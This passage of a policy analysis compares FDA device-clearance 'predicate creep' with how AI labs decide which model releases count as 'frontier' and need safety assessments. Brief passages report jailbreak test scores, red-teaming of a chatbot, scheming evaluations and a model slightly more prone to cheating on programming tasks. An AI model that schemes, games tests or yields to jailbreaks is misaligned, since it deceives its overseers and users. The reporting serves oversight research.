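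Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, use "predicate creep" to mean the accumulation of small differences until a device no longer resembles the last one for which anyone had real evidence of safety. They found that the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, had 50 ancestor devices in 15 FDA product categories, including forceps, freezing probes and a device for positioning an endoscope. This shows how much devices can change over a series of small steps, though it doesn't show that the robot is unsafe. Lefkovich and Rothenberg also accept that laboratory testing effectively controls the risk of small changes in most cases, which gives some support to the small-steps defence.

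It is harder to establish whether these chains cause harm. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, a 2023 paper in the medical journal JAMA, covers 510(k) devices that went through the most serious type of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 with known predicates, 44% had cited a predicate with a serious recall of its own. Devices cleared on the basis of such a predicate had 6.4 times the risk of a later serious recall compared with matched controls.

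*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), a larger study in the same issue, found a weaker link. It analyses about 35,000 devices, 11.4% of which manufacturers recalled. The chance of recall was about 9 percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls than for devices whose predicates had none, but it was slightly lower for devices whose newest predicate was older. A known defect in the reference therefore seems to matter more than the reference's age. Both studies are observational, and recalled predicates may be more common among types of device that are hard to make safely.

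Full assessment doesn't guarantee safety either. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that 97% of recalled devices had come through the 510(k) route, but that devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall. The law sends the riskiest devices to premarket approval, so this doesn't mean that stricter review makes devices less safe, but it does mean that dangerous products can pass it. Redberg herself noted in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that premarket approval doesn't always involve randomised trials. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes a later study of 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval. In it, Maryam Mooghali and colleagues found that most of what regulators could observe before approval had no significant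 association with later recalls, and concluded that monitoring after release was critical.

The FDA has defended the 510(k) route while changing parts of it. In early 2019 Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, and Shuren said in *FDA Statement* that they believed firmly in its merits, that thousands of devices go through it each year and that an old predicate doesn't make a new device unsafe. Most cleared devices stay on the market without serious trouble. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, counted 11 recalls of the most serious type among 3,194 devices. But Gottlieb and Shuren also introduced an optional version of the route for well-understood devices, which lets the manufacturer test its product against fixed performance criteria rather than directly against a predicate.

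The FDA had considered publishing a list of devices that relied on old predicates, but dropped the focus on age after public comments. It accepted that an older implant may have years of safety data, while a newer predicate may be better for software because it has modern security features. In its 2023 draft guidance, the FDA instead advises manufacturers to choose predicates that perform as expected and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

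The comparison with AI has limits. A device maker has to submit its claim at least 90 days before sale, and the FDA decides whether to accept it, while an AI developer bound only by a voluntary definition usually decides for itself. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within hours, while removing a hip implant requires surgery.

The FDA uses a stricter comparison when a manufacturer changes its own device. Under the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the manufacturer compares each new version with the last one the agency cleared, not the last one it sold, and should make a new submission once the changes together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This stops unreviewed changes from accumulating between clearances, as comparison with the last fully assessed model would in AI. It doesn't help if the cleared version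 differed only slightly from an earlier device that was never tested. The FDA eventually stopped relying on comparison for metal-on-metal total hips, and since May 2016 manufacturers have needed premarket approval to sell them, according to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*.

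## Releases described as not frontier

In early 2025 OpenAI described two new language models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, as not frontier. It published a long system card for GPT-4.5 but none for GPT-4.1.

### GPT-4.1 and its missing system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, with two smaller versions, mini and nano. At first, the models were available only to software developers through the API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to a model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, they outperformed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board". OpenAI also gave scores for GPT-4.5 and for two reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

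| Benchmark (scores in %) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 33.2 | 54.6 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| Aider polyglot, diff format (code editing) | 18.2 | 52.9 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.1 | 48.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 46.0 | 66.3 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
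| MultiChallenge (instructions over a long conversation) | 27.8 | 38.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 39.9 |

GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o on all fifteen scores that OpenAI listed for knowledge, coding and instruction following, and could take in about eight times as much text at once. OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July because GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many key tasks and cost much less. Developers who switched to GPT-4.1 would move from a model with a system card to one without.

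An OpenAI spokesperson said GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate system card. OpenAI had published safety reports with its earlier fine-tuned models, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. When CyberScoop asked about the policy, a spokesperson cited OpenAI's new safety framework, which covers releases with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards don't address, and a 2023 blog post that limited the company's promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The blog post's wording comes from the July 2023 White House commitments, so OpenAI was using a relative definition to explain why it had published no safety report for GPT-4.1.

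Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, but he said OpenAI should have been clearer about backing away from an earlier commitment to test them.

SplxAI, a red-teaming company, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 the same instructions for a financial-advice chatbot, including 11 security rules, and tested them in more than 1,000 simulated cases. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. However, SplxAI had written the instructions for GPT-4o, and it got better results after spending four or five hours on a new set. The tests suggest that businesses would have benefited from some documentation before they upgraded, but they provide no evidence about weapons or cyberattacks.

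On 14 May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini for all users. VentureBeat reported that the company had planned to offer GPT-4.1 only through the API, but users asked for it in ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, then defended the lack of a system card, arguing that GPT-4.1 added no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. OpenAI had released o3, its strongest reasoning model at the time, on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1.

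OpenAI also opened a website with safety scores for its models, which Abdullahi (2025), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*, presented as a step towards transparency after the criticism in April. GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 out of 1 on a standard test of whether it avoids unsafe answers and 0.96 against human-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). On StrongReject, a harder academic set of jailbreaks, it scored 0.23. GPT-4o had scored 0.37 on StrongReject in OpenAI's February card for GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025), so GPT-4.1 may have been easier to jailbreak than its predecessor, if OpenAI ran the test the same way both times.

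The scores the two outlets reported also cover factual accuracy and instruction following, but none measures whether GPT-4.1 could help someone make a weapon or attack a network. A system card would normally have added that information. OpenAI says the model stayed in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026.

### Whether the claim was true

OpenAI's claim can be true or false depending on the definition.

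| Definition | Model to compare with on 14 April 2025 | Was "not frontier" correct? |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023, with a rolling reference | The best released by anyone | Very probably |
| White House, July 2023, with the reference frozen at that date | GPT-4 | No |
| OpenAI's own best released model | o1 | Very probably |
| White House, September 2023 (own best produced) | o3, still unreleased | Yes |
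| Seoul, "match or exceed" | A group of unstated size | The wording doesn't settle it |
| Frontier Model Forum, current | Models in wide use since April 2024 or earlier | Almost certainly not |

The claim that GPT-4.1 was not frontier is well supported under the rolling version of the clause that OpenAI cited. o1 beat GPT-4.1 on twelve of the fifteen scores OpenAI listed for knowledge, coding and instruction following. GPT-4.1 scored higher on the other three, all in software engineering. Someone who gave programming most of the weight could still rank GPT-4.1 above o1, but few people would call it more powerful overall.

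OpenAI therefore didn't need o3 to make its case, and o3 is an awkward choice because the July clause seems to count only released models, and o3 was unreleased on 14 April. Heidecke's comparison worked for the ChatGPT launch in May, but it is a valid reason for publishing nothing in April only if an unreleased model can serve as the reference. The September 2023 wording allows that, since OpenAI must have produced o3 by 14 April, but OpenAI had signed the July version.

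If "current industry frontier" means the frontier of July 2023, the claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model is wrong, because GPT-4.1 was clearly better than the two-year-old GPT-4. OpenAI evidently didn't read the clause that way.

The Seoul commitments, which OpenAI also signed, are harder to apply to GPT-4.1. OpenAI called it "a leading model for coding" and claimed a record score on a test of understanding long videos. GPT-4.1 may have qualified as frontier if a model has to match the leaders in only one important ability, but not if it has to match them at most things.

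GPT-4.1 was almost certainly frontier under the Forum's twelve-month rule. Even GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had been in use for slightly less than a year when GPT-4.1 came out, and GPT-4.1 beat a later version of it on every listed score. But the rule only determines Forum membership, so it created no duty to publish a card.

OpenAI's test results for o3 are a better defence of the company than the label. In the card it published with o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that neither model reached its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. If o3 was stronger than GPT-4.1 at nearly everything, GPT-4.1 probably didn't reach the threshold either. That is reasonable evidence about GPT-4.1's abilities, although outsiders had to wait two days for it and draw the conclusion themselves. It is much weaker evidence about how well GPT-4.1 resisted misuse,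 because two models from one company can differ a lot in this, and GPT-4.1 did worse than o3 on StrongReject.

### GPT-4.5, the largest model OpenAI had made

OpenAI had used the same phrase seven weeks earlier, in the first version of its GPT-4.5 system card, dated 27 February 2025. OpenAI wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" and, in the same sentence, called it the company's largest language model. Its reasons were that GPT-4.5 had no frontier abilities that earlier reasoning models lacked, and that it did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research (a tool that searches the web and writes reports) on most of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities.

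OpenAI deleted the phrase hours later, "for reasons unclear", according to Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*. The newsletter Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* did call it a frontier model, chiefly because it was the biggest model the public had ever been able to try, but accepted that the extra size had produced no clear jump on the usual benchmarks. The disagreement is about whether to rank models by scale or by results. OpenAI's original sentence was probably right under a rolling reading, because the White House clause refers to power and GPT-4.5 trailed o1 on many reasoning tests.

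The "not frontier" label made no visible difference to the testing of GPT-4.5. OpenAI ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout the model's training and again on the final version. Apollo Research, an outside group, tested whether it would scheme against its users' instructions. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, had access to an earlier version for a week. Given 12 attempts at each hacking exercise, GPT-4.5 solved 53% of those at high-school level, 16% at college level and 2% at professional level. OpenAI rated the hacking risk as low.

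OpenAI found that GPT-4.5 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which met its threshold for medium risk. It considered the danger limited because such experts already know a great deal. Still, OpenAI thought this ability was worth tracking as an early warning, even in a model it had called non-frontier. The result is public because OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4.5 anyway, whereas no comparable result is public for GPT-4.1.

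On 15 April, the day after GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI used the word differently again. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised to keep publishing test findings "with each frontier model release", as it had done for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. That list made GPT-4.5 a frontier release after all, along with o3-mini, a small model that scored below o1 on several of the benchmarks in the GPT-4.1 announcement. OpenAI may have been using "frontier" loosely in a blog post, but then the label would be a poor guide to which future models will get a system card.

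### What is known about OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, explained why when reporters asked, and released some safety scores a month later. These public facts don't show whether OpenAI tested the model for dangerous capabilities and kept the results private.

Critics suspected commercial pressure. CyberScoop quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who thought AI companies were increasingly cutting corners on safety as they raced to release new systems. But she was responding to reports that OpenAI had shortened its testing time, and made no specific claim about GPT-4.1.

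A more innocent explanation is also plausible. OpenAI initially intended GPT-4.1 only for developers and was about to publish a full system card for a stronger model, so its staff may have thought people would learn little from a second one.

OpenAI has published nothing that settles why it included the sentence about GPT-4.5 and then deleted it. Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had originally intended the model to be GPT-5. Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned at the launch that it "won't crush benchmarks". The sentence may have been another attempt to lower expectations. It may then have been deleted because it undersold an expensive product, or because a lawyer disliked it.

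### Releases in 2026 that came with cards

OpenAI's more recent safety practice has been fuller. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a full set of safety tests before release, extra red-teaming for hacking and biology, and feedback from nearly 200 early users. This is unsurprising for a new flagship. The cheaper models and small updates that followed are more informative, because a relative definition could easily have exempted them.

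In June 2026 OpenAI previewed three GPT-5.6 models: the flagship, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. A rule that covers only models better than the company's previous best might have left out Terra, and presumably Luna too. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, treats all three as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

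Even Sol may not have been frontier under the July 2023 clause. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi read the card as evidence that Sol was a substantial improvement over GPT-5.5 but "still short of Mythos", an Anthropic model. If this is right and Mythos counts as released, the clause that OpenAI cited for GPT-4.1 would not have required a report on Sol either.

A month later OpenAI updated the version of Sol in ChatGPT and gave free users a new default model. The update kept the GPT-5.6 name but got its own card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The card distinguishes the July models from the August ones because the older versions remained in use in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. This is a clear improvement on 2025, when OpenAI mentioned in its GPT-4.1 announcement that it had gradually added many of the new model's improvements to GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the name.

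OpenAI called GPT-5.4 "a single frontier model", but its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names only the Thinking version, and some readers objected that it didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro. The dispute was over which versions count as one model. Companies can also narrow other words in a commitment. In 2025, Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" and so treated it as not fully released.

These cards show that a company can do much more than a relative definition requires. Anthropic also did so when it tested Claude Opus 4.1, an update that its own policy did not require it to assess in full. The definition could still do harm, though. Some of the 2026 cards may have been legally necessary, since California law now requires transparency reports, and a company can stop publishing purely voluntary cards at any time. OpenAI broke with its earlier habit of publishing them when it released GPT-4.1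 without one.

### A scorecard for the White House commitments

If a company can decide that a promise doesn't apply to a model, outsiders who grade the company on that promise have to decide whether they agree. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) graded all 16 companies that had signed the commitments. It broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company does external red-teaming or reports its safety evaluations. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

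OpenAI scored highest at 83%, the average was 52%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. They did better on public reporting, at 64%. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on about 76% of them. They attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

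Wang and colleagues quote both scope clauses but did not build them into the scoring. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at each company's flagship as of 31 December 2024. They justified this by saying that the September 2023 text focuses on leading models and names flagships, but those names are in the July text. The method they describe does not include checking whether a flagship was more powerful than the model the clause compares it with.

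This shortcut is probably fair for the companies that signed in September, because a flagship will usually have beaten the company's own previous best when it came out. It works less well for the July group. Inflection, for example, scored 0% on red-teaming, but the July clause required it to red-team its flagship only if that model was better than every model already on the market, which seems unlikely. The score means that the researchers found no public evidence of red-teaming, which doesn't show that Inflection broke its commitment.

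The researchers treated another kind of exemption more generously. They gave many companies full marks for watermarking sound and images because those companies made no models that produce either. If they had applied the same logic to the scope clauses, companies well behind the leaders could have received full marks for red-teaming without having red-teamed their models. The researchers understandably graded the flagship models anyway, since such scores would have followed the text but been of little use as a guide to safety.

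They mainly recommend that commitments specify what counts as evidence of compliance and that companies report publicly on what they did. For a relative clause, this would require a developer claiming an exemption to name its reference model and publish the comparison. OpenAI did part of this for GPT-4.1 by publishing the benchmark scores and later naming o3.

Because of the cut-off date, OpenAI's 83% doesn't cover GPT-4.1. A later round using the same method might also have missed it, because the researchers would have examined OpenAI's flagship, which GPT-4.1 wasn't. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other models may also be in scope. As long as a scorecard covers only flagships, a company can keep a high score by documenting its best model thoroughly, even if it releases any number of others with no report.

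## Comparing with the last model that was fully assessed

The simplest fix is to keep the relative test but change the model used for comparison. An anchored reference stays at the last model the developer fully assessed, rather than moving up with every release as a rolling reference does. Small improvements then add up until together they are large enough to meet the test. The FDA's rule for manufacturers that change their own devices works this way.

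Let *a* be the score of the last fully assessed model. Release *n* needs a full assessment if

*c*(*n*) > *a* + *m*

Once the developer has assessed release *n*, *a* becomes *c*(*n*). With a margin of 5 points, the invented series now looks like this:

| Release | Score | Last fully assessed model | Points above it | Full assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 103 | A0 (100) | 3 | No |
| A2 | 106 | A0 (100) | 6 | Yes |
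| A3 | 109 | A2 (106) | 3 | No |
| A4 | 112 | A2 (106) | 6 | Yes |
| A5 | 115 | A4 (112) | 3 | No |
| A6 | 118 | A4 (112) | 6 | Yes |

When each release is compared with the last fully assessed model, no unassessed release can be 5 or more points above that model, however many releases there are. Under a rolling reference with the same margin, the gap had reached 18 points by A6.

The rule also requires fairly few assessments. Each one comes only after a gain of more than 5 points, so 18 points of progress can trigger at most three, compared with six if the company had to assess every improvement. Making smaller releases wouldn't help the company avoid assessment. If it released eighteen updates of 1 point each, it would still have to assess the ones at 106, 112 and 118.

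Measurement error can delay an assessment but is unlikely to prevent one throughout a long series of releases. Suppose each score again has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A release whose true score is 6 points above the reference will show a gain of more than 5 points about 64% of the time. If it does not, the next update will be 9 points above the reference and will show such a gain about 92% of the time. Under a rolling reference, the true difference stays at 3 points for every update.

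But a small rise in score can bring a large rise in danger. In the earlier example of a ten-stage cyberattack, A4 completes the attack 43% of the time and A5 completes it 60% of the time. A5 scores only 3 points higher than A4, so the company can release it without a full assessment. A margin that is harmless at the start of the series may be too wide near the end, so a careful developer would narrow it as its models approached a dangerous ability.

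### Triggers in compute and time

Developers have no agreed capability scale on which to set a margin of 5 points, so the early safety frameworks measured the distance between models in effective compute and time. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a developer that uses three times as much compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, which raises effective compute ninefold.

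From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had undergone such an assessment. A model could qualify in two ways:

- It was notably more capable on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, which the policy defined as at least four times the effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

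This was an anchored reference in almost exactly the form described above. The time limit made sense because fine-tuning can improve a model considerably while adding little training compute.

The time limit had originally been three months. Anthropic explained that this pace made its teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and left too little time to improve their methods. Its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a review of the first year, which found that the company had finished its latest round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. A rushed assessment can miss a dangerous ability, so the longer interval was a reasonable trade, although it doubled the time in which unassessed changes could build up.

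Anthropic originally paired the fourfold margin with a safety buffer. Its tests were supposed to leave enough room below a dangerous threshold that a sixfold increase in effective compute wouldn't take a model over it. With this buffer, a developer could fairly safely skip assessing models with up to four times the effective compute of the last assessed one. But Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and found that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. In October 2024 it kept the fourfold margin but replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would change the results, which gave the margin much weaker support.

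OpenAI and Google DeepMind once had similar triggers for testing. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023) called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there had been a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

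The invented company's training compute rises only 1.75-fold, from 8 × 10^25 FLOP for A0 to 1.4 × 10^26 for A6. Whether A6 reaches any of the compute triggers therefore depends on how much the company's algorithms have improved. The table assumes that the company releases one update a month and, for the compute triggers, that it has assessed no model since A0.

| Rule | Gain in algorithmic efficiency needed for A6 to reach the compute trigger | Updates that reach the time trigger |
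|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 to 2026 (4 times, or six months) | 2.3 times | A6 |
| OpenAI, 2023 (more than 2 times) | More than 1.14 times | No fixed interval |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 (6 times, or three months) | 3.4 times | A3 and A6 |

Even an outsider who knew the company's exact training compute could not determine the missing efficiency figure. The time triggers are easier to check, because anyone can count the months between two releases.

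### What OpenAI and Google put in their place

OpenAI dropped the twofold trigger in April 2025. Section 3.2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), headed "Testing scope", covers any new or updated deployment that meets the test OpenAI cited for GPT-4.1, a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. It gives four examples:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, such as o1 or o3;
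- any agentic system (one that acts on its own over many steps) that substantially advances what such systems can do, including significant ones that OpenAI uses only internally;
- an existing model whose conditions of use change so much that the old reports no longer fit, for instance because OpenAI releases its weights;
- incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

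A distilled model is a smaller model trained on a larger one's answers. OpenAI adds in a footnote that if it has found a model to be below its "High" threshold, models it distils or fine-tunes from that model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless it has reason to believe their abilities have risen significantly.

The general test could catch a long series of small updates, because it depends on how close a model is to a threshold, and small steps do bring it closer. The example about updates is weaker. OpenAI doesn't say whether it measures the increase from the previous version or from the last one it tested fully, and the word "unexpectedly" leaves out increases that a company predicted. The invented company expects each of its six updates to add 3 points, and each one does, so none has an unexpected increase. The company would have to notice for itself that A6 now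 had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold.

It might not notice without running the tests. OpenAI runs its automated evaluations on every covered model before release, but it must first decide whether a model is covered. If that is unclear, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, decides.

When OpenAI announced the framework, it said it took this approach because better reasoning methods let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A doubling of compute is then a poor signal of when to test. Laboratory studies and expert red-teaming can't keep up with frequent releases, so OpenAI relies on automated tests for each covered model and adds "deep dives" by people when the committee wants more evidence. This division is sensible if the automated tests cover every update. They would cost far less than the deep dives, so there is little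 reason to leave small updates out.

Google DeepMind also moved away from fixed intervals in 2025. In its revised framework, it promised to regularly evaluate its most powerful models, along with models that might show an exceptional increase in capability over earlier ones. Like OpenAI's wording, this lets the developer decide how large an increase has to be to require evaluation.

### Claude Opus 4.1

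Anthropic publicly applied its "notably more capable" rule when it released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025. It compared the model with Claude Opus 4, which it had documented in a long system card in May (Anthropic, 2025). According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), Opus 4.1 met neither of the two criteria relative to Opus 4, so the policy required no new assessment. In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, thezvi concluded that testing the model and writing a card had been optional.

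Anthropic tested the model anyway, but used only automated tests for dangerous capabilities. It left out expert red-teaming and trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and it arranged no new tests by government partners before release. It also skipped one of its two sets of AI research tasks, a survey of staff who used the model, and tests that earlier models had mastered.

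| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 (average) | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Creative biology | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Second long virology task | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Average best speed-up of code that trains a language model | 2.99 times | 2.84 times |
| Harmless answers to requests that break Anthropic's rules | 97.3% | 98.8% |

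The results fit Anthropic's description of an incremental update. The biology scores have a margin of error of 0.09, so a difference of 0.01 is not meaningful, and Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than Opus 4 on several tests. In simulated conversations, Opus 4.1 was about 25% less likely to cooperate with extreme misuse, though it seemed slightly more prone to cheating on programming tasks. Less than three months had passed since Opus 4, well within the six-month limit.

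The other criterion is harder to check because the addendum contains no estimate of effective compute for either model. Readers have to infer from the test scores that the increase was less than fourfold.

Anthropic's threshold on the software test was 50%, or 21 of the 42 problems. Three updates like Opus 4.1 would raise the score from Opus 4's 16.6 to 22, which is over the threshold, but each would look incremental compared with the model before it. A developer with an anchored reference would compare the third update with Opus 4 and see the full gain of 5.4 problems.

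The voluntary tests were useful, but they were not a comprehensive assessment, so Opus 4 remained the reference under the policy's wording. Like OpenAI with GPT-4.1, Anthropic considered a model exempt, but it named the reference model, cited the rule and published scores for dangerous capabilities. The Claude Opus 4.5 system card later described that model's evaluations as mandated by Anthropic's policy.

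### Anthropic's rule since 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.0 replaced both triggers with regular Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models as of a given date, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports.

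Between reports, the policy still uses a comparison. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must do something similar within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

The regular reports are an improvement in one respect, because they cover public models whether or not they outperform any other model. A series of small updates can therefore stay out of them only for a limited time. However, a report's cut-off date may be up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. A model released just after the first cut-off could be in use for about seven months before a Risk Report covered it.

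The comparison is looser than before. "Significantly" has no numerical threshold, whereas "notably" had meant a fourfold increase. The reference model also no longer has to be fully assessed. An analysis in a system card "or other public artifact" is enough, so the reference can again move forward with each release instead of staying at the last fully assessed model.

Suppose the invented company follows this rule, treats 5 points as significant and publishes a short risk analysis with every update. Each short analysis makes that model the reference for the next one, which is only 3 points better, so none of the six updates from A1 to A6 triggers the special analysis. If the company had published nothing about A1, A3 and A5, then A2, A4 and A6 would all have triggered it.

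The public may learn more from six short analyses than from three long ones, and Anthropic's current cards are often quite long. Anthropic also aims to make its Risk Reports more thorough than its system cards, so the public should still get a fuller assessment every three to six months. A developer can easily avoid the problem by running light tests on every release but keeping the last model that had the full set of tests as the reference.

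### When another model's assessment stands in

Comparing a new model with the last one that was fully assessed assumes that a model no more capable than the assessed one is no more dangerous. Anthropic relied on this assumption in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. It concluded that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model, and that the risk of catastrophe from releasing Opus 4.8 remained low.

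*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic used this conclusion to justify having no new Risk Report. The critique argues that the results for Mythos Preview would apply to Opus 4.8 only if Opus 4.8 were no more capable in every relevant respect. The card reports two chemical and biological evaluations on which Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview. One tested whether the model could get around the screening that companies use to stop people ordering dangerous DNA, and the other involved predictions about RNA.

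Two better results don't show that Opus 4.8 was more dangerous overall. When two models with similar abilities are compared on many tests, the weaker one will score higher on a few by chance. Anthropic also ran its own evaluations of Opus 4.8 in the main risk areas rather than relying on the comparison alone. But the objection is right that "no more capable overall" isn't enough if the danger comes from one ability. A developer should at least run a fuller test wherever the new model scores higher.

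The critique also found that Opus 4.8 had become less robust to attacks when operating a computer. Comparing capabilities can't reveal this kind of change.

Companies with several product lines often face this difficulty. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from its cheaper line, and reported that it was less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 "on most of our tests". Anthropic still evaluated it under the policy. A less careful company could compare a new model with whichever assessed model made it look least novel.

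If the invented company fully assesses its internal model, which scores 120, and uses it as the reference for everything, it never has to assess any of the six updates. This is reasonable if the internal model and the updates share their training and safeguards, but much less so otherwise. Using a separate reference for each line would avoid the problem, but the company would then have to assess a small model that had caught up with what its large one could do a year earlier. It would also need a rule for the first model in a new line, which has no predecessor. The safest rule is to assess that model fully and compare later ones with the last assessed model in the same line.

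### Who measures the distance

Under all of these rules, the developer measures its own models, and the result determines how much work it has to do. Even people with the same data can disagree about where a model stands. METR wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) with access to a private version of the August 2026 report and a good deal of other unpublished data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. That disagreement was about a fixed threshold, and judging whether one model is "significantly" better than another leaves at least as much room for doubt.

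Effective compute is less objective than it sounds because it depends on which test the developer uses. To calculate it, a developer has to estimate how much compute its old methods would have needed to match the new model. Suppose the estimate is three times the compute of the last fully assessed model when the developer measures general knowledge, and six times when it measures programming. The new model is then under a fourfold trigger on the first test and over it on the second. The estimate is even less certain when the new model improves by running for longer before it answers, which may add very little to its training compute.

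Months are easier to count, but the amount of progress in a month changes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this with the company's own index of benchmark scores. At that rate, six months brings about as much improvement as eleven months used to. METR was confident that a faster rise in training compute was not the cause, so a trigger based on raw compute would not have adjusted for the change either. A six-month interval is also long enough to include all three of the unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026.

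A developer can also change a voluntary rule when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic doubled its time limit after a year and dropped it sixteen months later, while OpenAI gave up its compute trigger after about as long. Their stated reasons were mostly good, and Anthropic requires its board to approve policy changes and publishes a log of them. But an anchored reference only works over a long series of releases if the rule stays in place throughout. The invented company could follow the 5-point rule for A1 and then raise the margin to 10 just before releasing A2.

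## Fixed thresholds of training compute

Lawmakers have mostly set their statutory thresholds as an amount of training compute. A developer can't change these thresholds, though it can change a margin it set for itself.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is the standard example of a fixed threshold. It imposed reporting duties on developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers had to tell the government about such models while still planning them, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that both figures were placeholders until the Department of Commerce wrote more detailed technical conditions.

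President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then, compute had become the common first measure for identifying models that need oversight, as Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) observed in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 now use the same 10^26 threshold, according to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

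### Why lawmakers count operations

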